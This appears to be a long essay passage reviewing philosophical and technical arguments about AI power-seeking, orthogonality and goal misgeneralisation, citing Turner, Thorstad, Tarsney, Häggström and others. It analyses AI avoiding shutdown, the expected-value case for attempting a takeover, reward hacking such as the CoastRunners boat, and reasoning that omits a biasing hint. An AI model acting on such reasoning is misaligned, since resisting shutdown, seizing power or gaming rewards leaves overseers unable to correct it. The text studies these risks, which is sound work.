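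In a follow-up, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption of perfect planning. Their result covers decision procedures that are "retargetable", meaning that changing their settings can redirect them from one outcome to another. For example, an agent that picks the best of the four end states 70% of the time and otherwise picks one at random still chooses shutdown in one case in four, as a perfect planner would, since 0.7 × ¼ + 0.3 × ¼ = ¼.

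### Three claims about power

The philosopher David Thorstad, whose objections to an intelligence explosion came up earlier, doubts that any of this supports fears of a takeover. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

1. **Goal Realization:** power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals.
2. **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power.
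3. **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of agents would be likely to pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization in his one-sentence definition of instrumental convergence. Thorstad objects that agents usually have several goals and will not sacrifice all the others to one. Money would help him achieve many of his aims, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, the law and other people. Goal Pursuit also leaves open how much power an agent will want. Thorstad hopes to receive his salary every month, which is a modest pursuit of power, but few people would commit a serious crime for money, and hardly anyone seeks permanent control of the world.

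The existential risk argument requires Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The coffee robot example supports Goal Realization, and it supports Goal Pursuit for a machine whose only goal is coffee. Thorstad asks whether the theorems support anything stronger, and raises three objections.

### Avoiding shutdown and taking over

Thorstad's first objection is that the theorems are about resisting shutdown, not taking over. Resistance to shutdown would help explain why people could not stop a machine that was already trying to take over, but it is no reason to think a machine would try. To connect the two, Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at everyone else's expense. Thorstad finds little argument for this conjecture. An agent can keep its options open without taking everything, and becoming better able to save the whales also counts as gaining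 power in the theorems' technical sense.

This objection refutes the claim that Turner's theorems predict a takeover, but the theorems still bear on whether people could correct a misbehaving machine. In the Facebook debate, LeCun relied on people being able to change a machine's objective whenever it misbehaved. A machine that avoids shutdown, even by harmless-looking means, weakens that safeguard whether or not it seeks to rule the world.

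An older theorem does concern resources. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares imagined a universe divided into regions, with an agent that moves resources between them and adds up how much it values the result in each. Their main finding, as Thorstad (2024) explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, is that if the agent can gain more elsewhere by plundering a region than the state of that region could matter to it, all its best plans involve taking resources from that region. For example, if the state of the region where people live could change the agent's total by at most 10 units, and the region's resources would add 15 units elsewhere, the agent takes them.

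The theorem does not determine the figure of 10. If the designers made the region worth 1,000 units, the agent would lose by plundering it for 15 and might send resources there instead. Thorstad comments that we already knew that agents who care nothing for humanity would treat it badly. As an example, he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them up every morning. The theorem also shows that caring a little may not be enough if the agent could gain a lot. That is a useful warning, but the theorem doesn't establish how much a real machine would care.

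### A harmless place with more options

The second objection is that the counting argument, which implied that the machine would avoid shutdown, can also imply that it would put itself to sleep. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a network of states that he calls Dreamland. An agent that enters can never leave, but it can move freely between the states inside, each of which is a harmless internal process such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has nine states and the outside world still has three end states, a patient agent prefers Dreamland whenever one of the nine has the highest of the twelve rewards, which happens in three cases out of four.

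Thorstad thinks either response to this is awkward for Turner and colleagues. If they accept the result, designers could easily remedy the danger by giving every machine a large enough Dreamland. If they reply that an intelligent agent would see that all the dreams are much alike, they abandon the counting that produced the original result. Thorstad is quite sympathetic to that reply.

If the agent gives all nine dreams the same reward, they count as one state, and its chance of preferring Dreamland falls back to one in four. But the agent might also be indifferent between A, B and C. Those would then count as one state too, and the chance would rise to one in two. So the chance depends on which states the agent rewards differently, and a list of states doesn't include that information.

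A defender can say that people will mostly give machines goals about the outside world, such as delivering coffee or curing diseases. Dreams make no difference to such a goal, whereas a machine that stays on can affect the world in many ways that do. This sensible answer probably preserves the conclusion about shutdown for many useful machines. But it assumes something about what goals machines will have, and the theorems were supposed to hold without any such assumption.

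### Shuffled goals and actual machines

Thorstad's third objection is that we can learn little about an actual agent from facts about shuffled rewards, because an agent acts on the values it has. He imagines a choice between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, which he values at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Randomly shuffling those values among the four options would put helping her first in only one case in four, like shutdown in the example above. But it isn't luck that Thorstad is not a criminal. His values came from his upbringing and his capacity to learn, neither of which works by random shuffling. Adding more crimes to the list would lower the fraction of shuffles that put helping her first, without making him more dangerous.

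This is his best objection, because it challenges the step from "most goals" to "a likely goal". Turner and colleagues partly anticipated it. They wrote that, without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under their conditions. But they noted that we do have other information, since designers aim for good goals, and that it may be hard to find goals that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

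A rough calculation shows how much the theorems could still matter. Suppose designers have a 95% chance of producing a machine that accepts shutdown, and that when they fail, its goal is effectively random. If there are three possible end states besides shutdown, the machine has a 0.05 × 0.75 chance of avoiding shutdown, or just under 4%. With 99 others, the chance is just under 5%. The designers' failure rate therefore matters much more than the number of end states. Reducing it from 5% to 1% would keep the chance below 1%, however many end states there were. The assumption that failures are random is also doubtful, and Thorstad argues that capable systems trained on human knowledge would make much milder mistakes.

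In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to account for training in the mathematics. Several goals can fit everything an agent did in training but call for different actions in situations it has never met. Clark (2026) reports in *The Veto Variable* that they argued an agent with one of these goals would be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Clark notes that their result is analytical, not experimental, and assumes the agent acquires such a goal. The result answers part of Thorstad's objection because it excludes goals that training would have ruled out. But Thorstad could reply that an agent's goals needn't be random in new situations, just as someone who has never met an old lady at a crossing doesn't have random values about robbing her.

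### What random desires favour

In "Instrumental Divergence", the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tested instrumental convergence by asking what an agent would tend to do if its desires were chosen at random. He found that the agent would be biased towards certain choices but not guaranteed to make them, and that there were fewer such biases than Bostrom's thesis suggests. According to Thorstad, Gallow found that these agents lean towards keeping their options open, preserving their present desires and leaving less of the future to chance. The list does not include power over other people. Gallow also argues that disempowering humanity could reduce an agent's options, since it might leave fewer others to interact with.

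The list also omits survival. Clark quotes Gallow's conclusion that "we should not give better than even odds" to such an agent promoting its own survival. The world continues after an agent's death, and that world may satisfy a randomly chosen desire as well as one in which the agent lives, even though a dead agent can't do anything.

Clark replies that some goals require the agent to keep working for a time, and an early shutdown is a loss for those goals by definition, so there is no need to count random desires. This is a good reply for useful machines, because people mostly build agents to do work that takes time. But Clark accepts that no one can predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

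### Tarsney's partial defence

The philosopher Christian Tarsney thinks Gallow and Thorstad have found real gaps, but that the original idea contains some truth. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), he replaces Turner's endless sequence of rewards with a finite series of choices that leads to a final outcome. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. He assumes that the agent maximises expected value and that we know nothing about its goals, except that it prefers some outcomes to others.

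Suppose one choice would give the agent every lottery that another choice would, plus some extra ones. Tarsney proves that the agent is then more likely than not to make the choice with the extra lotteries. If those lotteries extend the range in every direction, as more money or computing power might, the agent is practically certain to make that choice and will even accept a small risk to do so.

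Tarsney also concludes that survival is a convergent goal, contrary to Gallow. He assumes that an agent that stays alive and does nothing gets the same lottery over outcomes as one that dies, so survival can only add options. He calls this an idealisation, and his conclusion depends heavily on it. If other people react to a machine merely because it is running, for example by spending money to guard against it, then staying on and doing nothing differs from being off, and dying might give the agent an option that it would not have if it survived.

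Most real choices open some options and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank all such choices in a way that predicts what an agent with unknown goals will do. His example works with three or more outcomes. With four, the agent can either rule out one outcome and leave the other three equally likely, or give one outcome a probability of 1/2 and the others 1/6 each. The table shows the chance that the agent gets an outcome it likes.

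| The agent's goal | Rules out one outcome | Raises one outcome to 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Likes three outcomes and dislikes one | 100% | 83% |
| Likes one outcome and dislikes three | 33% | 50% |

We can't say which choice an agent would regard as more powerful without knowing how easy it is to please. An agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent the one bad outcome, while one that is hard to please wants the power to promote the one good outcome.

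The problem nearly disappears when an agent can gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No agent that maximises expected value could do better, whatever its goals, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. He therefore expects such power to tempt most of these agents, unless they already have very good prospects without it or would lose a great deal by seeking it.

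Whether a machine should expect to gain from attempting a takeover depends on its chance of success and on how much it would get without one. Suppose that getting everything it wants is worth 1 to the machine, a successful takeover is worth nearly 1, and a failed attempt is worth 0. If it can expect 0.3 by leaving people in charge, it does better to attempt a takeover whenever the chance of success is above about 30%. If it can expect 0.95, the chance must be above about 95%. A machine that gets most of what it wants by cooperating therefore has little reason to attempt a takeover, even if its goals differ somewhat from ours.

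Tarsney's results thus give us most reason to worry about a machine far ahead of all its rivals, like the one Bostrom describes. They apply much less to a world of many competing AI systems, companies and governments, where no one can hope for absolute power and seeking more of it is risky. Tarsney also allows that an agent might dislike power-seeking in itself, in which case even a large increase in power might not tempt it. He doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random, but he thinks a 50% chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about.

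### Turner's own doubts

Turner at first drew much stronger conclusions from his work than his critics would accept. In his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) predicted that most objectives that people could formally specify would give a very intelligent AI a reason to take over the world. He estimated a chance of about 70% that AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years unless the field changed course. He had been more cautious in the earlier paper with Smith and other co-authors, where they wrote that their results did not prove that superintelligent agents would seek power.

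He later became uneasy about using the theorems as a guide to real AI. On his website, TurnTrout, he calls the study of optimal policies "misleading as an alignment frame" and instead recommends the follow-up with Tadepalli, which he says at least "has a shot of being applicable to realistic agents and training processes".

He gives a reason for this unease in a note above his original post on the theorems, also on TurnTrout. He writes that reward only "chisels circuits into the AI". In the theorems, reward is the agent's goal, and the agent looks for whatever plan earns the most, but in training, reward is a signal that strengthens whatever computations came before it. The resulting system may have learned to do a task without ever caring about the reward, much as a child given sweets for practising the piano may grow up to love music and not sweets. A theorem about the best way to maximise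 a reward function therefore does not necessarily describe a system trained with that function.

Turner's doubts therefore resemble Thorstad's third objection, though his come from machine learning. Both men think we have to know how a machine acquired its goals to predict what it will do. The follow-up theorem, which Turner prefers, doesn't fully solve this problem. Clark notes that it covers more ways of making decisions, but its "tends to" still refers to a majority of shuffled objectives, not to any particular agent.

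### What a stronger theorem would have to show

A theorem that supported Catastrophic Goal Pursuit would have to start from the goals that training is likely to produce and give each a realistic probability, instead of counting every shuffled version of a goal equally. Krakovna and Kramár took a step towards this by excluding goals that don't fit the training. But someone would still have to work out which of the remaining goals a system is likely to learn, and nobody can calculate that from the structure of a decision problem. The theorem would also need a rule for when two outcomes are different enough to count separately. Otherwise anyone could reverse its conclusion by counting extra outcomes, such as dreams on one side or crimes on the other.

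To predict a takeover, a theorem would also have to account for how strongly an agent prefers one option to another, whereas Turner's voting only counts which option it prefers. The theorem would have to compare what the agent could gain from permanent control with the risk of failure, what it could get by cooperating, and the value it places on human beings. That last value matters a lot. In the earlier example of the agent and its regions, the same agent plunders people at a value of 10 and protects them at 1,000.

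Finally, the theorem would have to show that the agent's power comes at other people's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any topping that one of them suggested. By his definition, each has absolute power over the pizza, but not at the others' expense. The friends would compete for power if they wanted different toppings and refused to give way. People and machines with conflicting goals would probably compete too, but Tarsney leaves others to work out the conditions under which one agent's power comes at another's expense, and Turner and colleagues said that they did not yet understand those conditions either.

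## Would a superintelligence be too sensible to cause a catastrophe?

The power-seeking theorems assume an agent with fixed goals, but people can change theirs. Someone who notices that a hobby is ruining their family life can give it up. If a superintelligence would likewise notice that paperclips are not worth a human life, it could start with almost any goal and still be harmless by the time it was powerful.

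### Brilliant and stupid at once

Calo doubts that a machine could be "so primitive" that it pursues one arbitrary goal, "yet so advanced" that it can outwit all of humanity. He considers this about as unlikely as a malicious machine that sets out to rule the world, but he doesn't explain why a machine could not be both.

Steven Pinker argues the point more fully in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where he calls such scenarios "self-refuting". The engineers would have to be gifted enough to build an all-powerful machine, yet foolish enough to put it in charge of the universe without testing it. LeCun made a similar point about safeguards in the Facebook debate. The machine would have to be clever enough to rewire brains, yet cause havoc through "elementary blunders of misunderstanding". One of Pinker's examples is a machine that floods a town to keep the water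 behind a dam at the right level. He says the ability to balance conflicting goals is part of intelligence, not an extra that engineers might forget to install.

Pinker's argument about the machine treats indifference as misunderstanding. A tax adviser who finds a loophole usually knows what the legislators intended, but uses it anyway because he works for his client. Similarly, the machine at the dam might know that the flood would horrify its owners, but have a goal that concerns only the water level. In an interview excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?*, Pinker calls a system that pursues one goal while "oblivious" to every other goal "artificially stupid". That is fair if the system doesn't know about the other goals, but a system that knows about them and doesn't share them is dangerous without being stupid.

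Pinker's own essay supports this distinction. A few paragraphs before the dam example, he writes that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence". If that is right, a machine with a single goal will not gain a second one by being intelligent, so it will have no conflicting goals to balance.

### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make a more careful objection. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the case for existential risk roughly as follows:

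1. People may well build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

An argument like this works only if its key word keeps the same meaning throughout. Feathers are light, and nothing light is dark, but it doesn't follow that no feathers are dark, because "light" first refers to weight and then to colour. Müller and Cannon think the meaning of "intelligence" changes in the same way. In the first premise, it means general intelligence of the human sort, which includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. In the second, it means instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding ways to reach a given goal. They accept each premise in its own sense, but then the conclusion does not follow. If the word has one meaning throughout, they argue, one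 of the premises becomes doubtful:

| Meaning of "intelligence" in both premises | Premise 1: superintelligence is coming and nobody could control it | Premise 2: any goal is possible |
|---|---|---|
| General | Plausible | Doubtful, because the machine could reconsider its goal |
| Instrumental | Doubtful, because the machine could not see beyond its task | Plausible |

Müller and Cannon appeal to human experience when discussing the general meaning of intelligence. A person brought up to count grains of sand could wonder whether it was worth doing, and stop. People sometimes revise their goals and act on the new ones, so it would be odd if a much greater intellect could not.

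To illustrate the instrumental meaning, Müller and Cannon use AlphaGo, a program that plays Go better than any person but threatens nobody, because it knows nothing beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose. They compare this wider view to that of a general, who has to keep deciding which battles are worth fighting, while a foot soldier only works out how to carry out an order. They see no reason why a machine that could think about banks and off switches couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

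They accept that a merely instrumental AI could still do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and they acknowledge that they may have made a mistake.

One way to repair the argument is to avoid the word "intelligence". Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, point out that the danger depends on how good a system is at tasks that bring power, such as persuasion, trading and weapons development, and they suggest the term "supercapability". The premises then become that people may build a supercapable system they cannot control, and that such a system could have almost any goal. Müller and Cannon could reply that no machine could outmanoeuvre people without understanding them, including their moral beliefs. That is probably true, but a con artist can understand his victims' moral beliefs without acting on them. The remaining disagreement is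 about whether a machine that understood morality would act on it.

### Judging a goal by a goal

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could think about its goals, but argues that it would rarely change them. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make paperclips considers whether it would be better to protect ecosystems. While it is deciding, its only standard of "better" is still the number of paperclips, so it keeps that goal.

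Häggström also describes a case in which the machine would change its goal. A more powerful AI captures it and orders it to make protecting ecosystems its goal. If the machine obeys, its captor will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as large as Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and any paperclips that turn up. The machine obeys because that leads to more paperclips.

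Häggström gives a similar answer about the Go machine. It could consider the statement that killing all humans has negative utility, but it might reject it as false, because "utility" for this machine means games won. Greater intelligence makes a machine less likely to believe false statements, such as that the moon is green cheese. Someone could instead make the factual claim that killing everyone would reduce the balance of pleasure over suffering in the world. The machine could accept that, but Häggström imagines it responding, "Yes, but so what".

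This reply assumes that the machine judges the future by its present values. Southan, Ward and Semler showed that a machine can choose its means rationally without doing so, though designers may still build machines that do. Häggström also admits that his reasoning is a little circular. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine could not rise above its narrow goal, Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. That answer assumes that a superintelligence can have a stable final goal of this kind, which is part of what Müller and Cannon dispute.

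Müller and Cannon's evidence from human experience is not very strong either. Someone brought up to count sand also gets hungry, bored and lonely, and can judge the counting by those other concerns, but a machine with a single goal would have nothing else to judge that goal by. Bales and colleagues add that some people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without any such self-examination. Müller and Cannon have good evidence that an intelligent agent can abandon a bad goal, but people would be safe only if superintelligent agents did so almost every time, and before they did any harm.

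Häggström credits the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong with an idea that falls between these two positions. Reflection might gradually change a machine's goals until it settled on one of a limited number of stable goals. If so, designers could not give a superintelligence whatever lasting goal they liked, but they could try to start it close to a stable goal that would be good for people.

### Knowing what is right and doing it

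Philosophers disagree about whether someone can understand that an act is right without being at all inclined to do it. Internalists believe that a sincere moral judgement always brings some motivation with it. Immanuel Kant held that a more rational being has both a better grasp of morality and a stronger motive to follow it. Externalists think that a person can know that stealing is wrong and not care.

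David Hume argued that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. If he was right, learning that a donation would save a child's life leads someone to give money only if they also have a suitable desire, such as wanting the child to live. A machine without any such desire could learn every fact about human suffering and still have no motive to prevent it.

Bostrom notes that his orthogonality thesis does not require Hume to be right about motivation. Even if moral beliefs always bring some motivation, as internalism holds, a stronger desire can outweigh it, as when people break promises they know they should keep. Internalism would therefore make a superintelligence safe only if moral motivation always outweighed other desires.

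According to Häggström, intelligence alone would make a machine moral only if three things were true: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover it, and any such agent that discovers it will act on it. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Philosophers dispute all three conditions. If each had a 60% chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 0.6³, or about 22%.

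Even that would not be enough to protect people, because the true morality might not favour keeping them alive. Bostrom considers the possibility that only pleasure matters. A superintelligence that acted on this would convert all the matter it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are far from the best material. He suggests a compromise that would set aside the Milky Way for people and other animals and convert nearly everything else. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, although they don't endorse that conclusion.

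They also consider a defender who says that no goal is better than any other, so a machine could not discover a better one by reflecting. They reply that this person's warnings about extinction would express only a personal ethics, which nobody could usefully discuss. Häggström, who doubts that there is an objective morality, calls this a straw man and says that he discusses ethics almost every day. People can also try to prevent their own deaths without proving that those deaths would be objectively bad.

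### Machines that know what people mean

If Häggström is right, a brilliant machine with a terrible goal is possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises a tendency to defend the claim that such machines are possible and then treat it as a reason to think they are likely. How likely they are depends on how people build AI.

In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023), the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argue that language models have made a catastrophe much less likely. They discuss systems that combine a language model with files that record the system's goals, beliefs and plans in ordinary sentences. In one experiment, agents of this type lived in a simulated town called Smallville. The software recorded what each agent observed, and the language model picked out the important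 memories and wrote a plan for the next day. One agent, Sam Moore, had the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking the other residents for their votes.

Designers can give a language agent its goal in plain English instead of a mathematical formula. In an older experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, so they rewarded it for raising the bottom of the red brick. It learned to turn the brick upside down instead. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that a language agent would know that this doesn't count as stacking. They add that people could read its plans and stop it if they found anything dangerous.

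To estimate the effect on the risk, they start from figures by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, which imply a chance of about 10% that general AI, if it arrives, leads to a catastrophic loss of control. They then calculate two lower figures:

| Step, assuming the ones before it | Carlsmith | Smaller reduction | Larger reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe general AI is much harder to build than unsafe | 40% | 20% | 4% |
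| Some systems seek power | 65% | 49% | 32.5% |
| They permanently disempower humanity | 40% | 20% | 4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| **All four** | **10%** | **1.9%** | **0.05%** |

The two lower totals rest on the same arguments but differ by a factor of almost 40. Most of the gap comes from whether a "very substantial" reduction means halving a probability or dividing it by ten. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini present the numbers as illustrations, and the numbers are too uncertain to use as forecasts.

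Their argument also depends on how language agents worked in 2023. They consider whether the underlying model might have its own goals and secretly promote them while planning, say, a Valentine's Day party. They reply that the model has no reason to mislead anyone because nobody tells it that its words control an agent. This reply is weaker now that companies train models themselves to use tools and carry out long tasks. Such a model may well be able to tell that it is acting, and its training may have given it goals that aren't written in the agent's files.

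Reading an agent's plans is also useful only if they contain its real reasons. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite an experiment in which researchers used a hint in the question to bias a model's answer, and the model then justified the answer without mentioning the hint. They are not very worried about this, partly because the researchers introduced the bias on purpose.

A machine that understands instructions well is also more useful to someone with bad intentions. When a critic raised this problem, Kirk-Giannini stressed that their claim concerned only catastrophes in which people lose control of AI.

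### GPT-4o and the cure for cancer

Stuart Russell imagines people asking a superintelligence to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it has given tumours to every living person, because that is the fastest way to test new drugs. Thorstad told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was far from the best available, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours, it replied that it would not, because the purpose was to save lives and end suffering, not to cause needless harm.

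GPT-4o's answer is good evidence that it understands what people want when they ask for a cure. A far more capable system would presumably understand this at least as well, so Calo and Pinker were right to doubt stories in which a superintelligence kills everyone because it takes an instruction too literally.

But the answer is poor evidence of how a system would act, because a dangerous machine that understood the question would probably say no as well. An employer learns little by asking job applicants whether they would steal. Suppose there is a 90% chance that a system is harmless, that a harmless system would refuse 99% of the time, and that a dangerous one would refuse 95% of the time. After a refusal, the chance that the system is harmless is

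(0.90 × 0.99) / (0.90 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.95) ≈ 0.904,

so the answer has raised it from 90% to only 90.4%.

Thorstad's question was also easy, because it named the atrocity and GPT-4o only had to write a reply. A system that spent months running a laboratory would face less obvious choices, such as whether to start a trial before the safety checks were complete, and often nobody would ask it about them. We would have to observe its conduct during such work to learn whether it applied what it understood.

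Developers can use a model's understanding without assuming that the model will always act on that understanding. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest having a model such as GPT-4 grade every plan for danger and automatically blocking any plan that fails. The model that wrote the plan would not need moral motives, as long as it could not act without approval and the weaker grading model could recognise harmful plans written by a much more capable model.

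## Can training produce goals that nobody programmed?

Calo allowed one exception to the claim that a superintelligence would have no motive to dominate the world: it might seek to if someone programmed it to. This assumes that designers write a machine's goals, as they once wrote the rules of a chess program, but engineers build modern AI systems differently.

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. They start out as random numbers. In reinforcement learning, the network acts, a separate program scores the result, and the training software nudges every parameter in the direction that should raise the score:

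θ ← θ + η∇J(θ).

Here θ stands for all the parameters, J(θ) is the average reward that a network with those parameters earns, ∇J(θ) is the direction in which that average rises fastest, and η sets the size of the step. After many steps, engineers stop and keep θ. Somebody wrote the code that calculates the reward, but it is part of the training program. The finished system runs without that code and has no line that states its goal.

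Bales and colleagues describe two ways in which training can produce something other than what the designers wanted. The designers may reward the wrong behavior, or they may reward the right behavior and the system may learn some other goal that happened to earn the reward.

### The wrong reward

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The engineers wanted it to win races but rewarded it for points, which the game gives for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets every time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the course, it scored 20% more on average than human players. Thorstad gives a similar example, in which an agent that was rewarded for seeing fewer dry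 tomato plants put a bucket over its head.

A defender of Calo could answer that someone programmed this behaviour in by choosing points as the reward, but nobody chose the circling or knew that it would earn the most points. LeCun's answer in the Facebook debate is stronger: people can notice a bad objective and replace it. This works well when the failure is easy to see, as it was when the boat caught fire.

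OpenAI suggested several remedies. An agent could learn from recordings of people, most of whom try to finish the race, or people could judge its play directly. It could also train on many games and learn the general idea that the goal of a race is to finish. But an agent trained on games in which driving off the road carries only a small penalty might treat it as minor where it is serious.

### The right reward and the wrong goal

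In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents by rewarding exactly the behavior the researchers wanted. In one experiment, the agent moved through a maze that contained keys and locked chests. Opening a chest used up a key and earned a reward, while picking up a key earned nothing. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed what it was already carrying.

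Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the one its reward specified. An agent that gets stuck has a different and less worrying fault.

A simplified version of the game shows why training did not cure the agent of hoarding. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares levels that have 3 keys and 10 chests with levels that have 10 keys and 3 chests. Suppose that each key or chest takes one step, and that a chest loses 5% of its value with every step that passes before the agent opens it. The agent can open three chests on either kind of level, and its total reward depends on when it opens them:

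| Level | Uses each key at once | Collects every key first | Cost of hoarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | 2.45 | 2.32 | 5% |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | 2.45 | 1.62 | 34% |

An agent that trains only on the first kind of level loses little reward by hoarding keys. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys may also be an easier goal to learn, because the agent finds keys more often than it opens chests.

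The keys matter to Bostrom's argument because the agent had no use for them except to open chests, yet it ended up pursuing them when they no longer helped. Bales and colleagues describe an agent that learned to collect shields as protection against monsters and kept collecting them where there were no monsters. If money, computing power or influence helped a more capable system throughout its training, it might come to pursue them for their own sake. LeCun's first answer to Russell, that the robot's reason to protect itself disappears once it has delivered the coffee, would not apply to such a system.

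A small change to training can be enough to fix the problem. In the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved it, the agent usually ran past it to the end. Putting the coin somewhere random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that scattering coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

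But engineers can use this remedy only if they know which two things to separate. In another of Langosco's experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. It couldn't tell from its training whether colour or shape mattered, because it had been rewarded only for reaching yellow lines. A system that trains on much of the internet will meet too many coincidences of this kind for its designers to vary them all.

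### Goals copied from people

LeCun and Zador trace the urge to dominate to evolution, which AI systems never went through. But language models learn to predict text written by people, who did evolve. That text includes politicians' memoirs, accounts of palace coups, and emails from employees seeking promotion. A model predicts such writing better if it can work out what an ambitious person wants and is likely to do to get it.

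Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope are critics of the case for AI catastrophe, but their account of where goals come from allows for training to produce goals that nobody programmed. They argue in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024) that if the training data show behaviour that we would describe as pursuing a goal, a system that imitates the data well will behave in a way that we can describe similarly. They find this reassuring because it lets researchers predict an AI's goals by studying its data instead of speculating about alien motives. How reassuring it is depends on the data, however, and they acknowledge that the data may contain contradictory patterns and that nobody knows which will have most influence in unfamiliar situations.

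A model can write a tyrant's speech without having a tyrant's goals. Human writing also contains a great deal of kindness and many warnings about tyrants, and developers train their models further to act as helpful assistants. Imitation may therefore do more good than harm, and OpenAI suggested it as one remedy for the boat's behavior. But imitation weakens LeCun's argument, because a machine that did not evolve can still pick up evolved motives by imitating humans.

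### How single-minded a useful machine must be

An unintended goal does little harm if the system pursues it only in ordinary ways. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, contrasts utility maximisers with "pseudo-agents". A utility maximiser always takes the option that scores best on a single measure, so it has a reason to control anything that might help. A pseudo-agent pushes towards a goal without taking every opportunity to advance it. Every real system is a pseudo-agent to some degree, because perfect maximisation would take too much computation. Pseudo-agents range from an ordinary thermostat to something close to a maximiser, such as a machine that influences your culture and builds a mining empire to keep your room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit.

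Grace imagines a household robot made of a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably, but it would never look for new ways to get a tidy house or try to make itself more single-minded. She thinks customers might prefer machines of this kind, since employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company's interests in unforeseen ways. An AI that worked for Walmart could forecast sales and plan strategy without trying to manipulate everyone's brains. Its goals might also be short-term. Someone who cares only about winning her current timed chess game has no reason to spend the time gathering resources to improve her play.

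This argument is good for routine work but weaker for research, where customers pay for a solution because they don't know how to find it, and a machine that never looked for new methods would be of little use. Grace also accepts that the market will probably favour more single-minded machines than is best for society, because other people bear some of the harm.

### How wrong a goal must be

Grace also doubts that small errors in a machine's values would be catastrophic. People's values differ, and most of us don't regard a future shaped by a neighbour's values as a disaster. If training puts a machine's values within the range of human ones, the future may be no worse than one shaped by humans.

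The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that value is fragile, because a machine that shared all our values except our dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect moment forever. Grace replies that a face without a nose is also badly wrong, but image generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory, or a philosopher trying to list everything people value, might leave something out entirely, but a system that learns from plenty of examples is more likely to get everything slightly wrong.

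Her comparison works best for systems that produce typical examples. An image generator produces a typical face rather than searching billions of pictures for the one that scores highest on a learned measure of being a face. An agent that compares plans does search for the highest score, and it may find a plan that scores well only because the measure is wrong. Belrose and Pope give an example in which a hospital's software generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that seems least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans to choose from, they expect it to pick something like cleaning the operating room constantly and never operating. They use the example to argue, fairly, that a powerful search need not lead to plots against the hospital. But the patient still goes untreated, because the search has turned a small error in the measure into a large one in the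 result.

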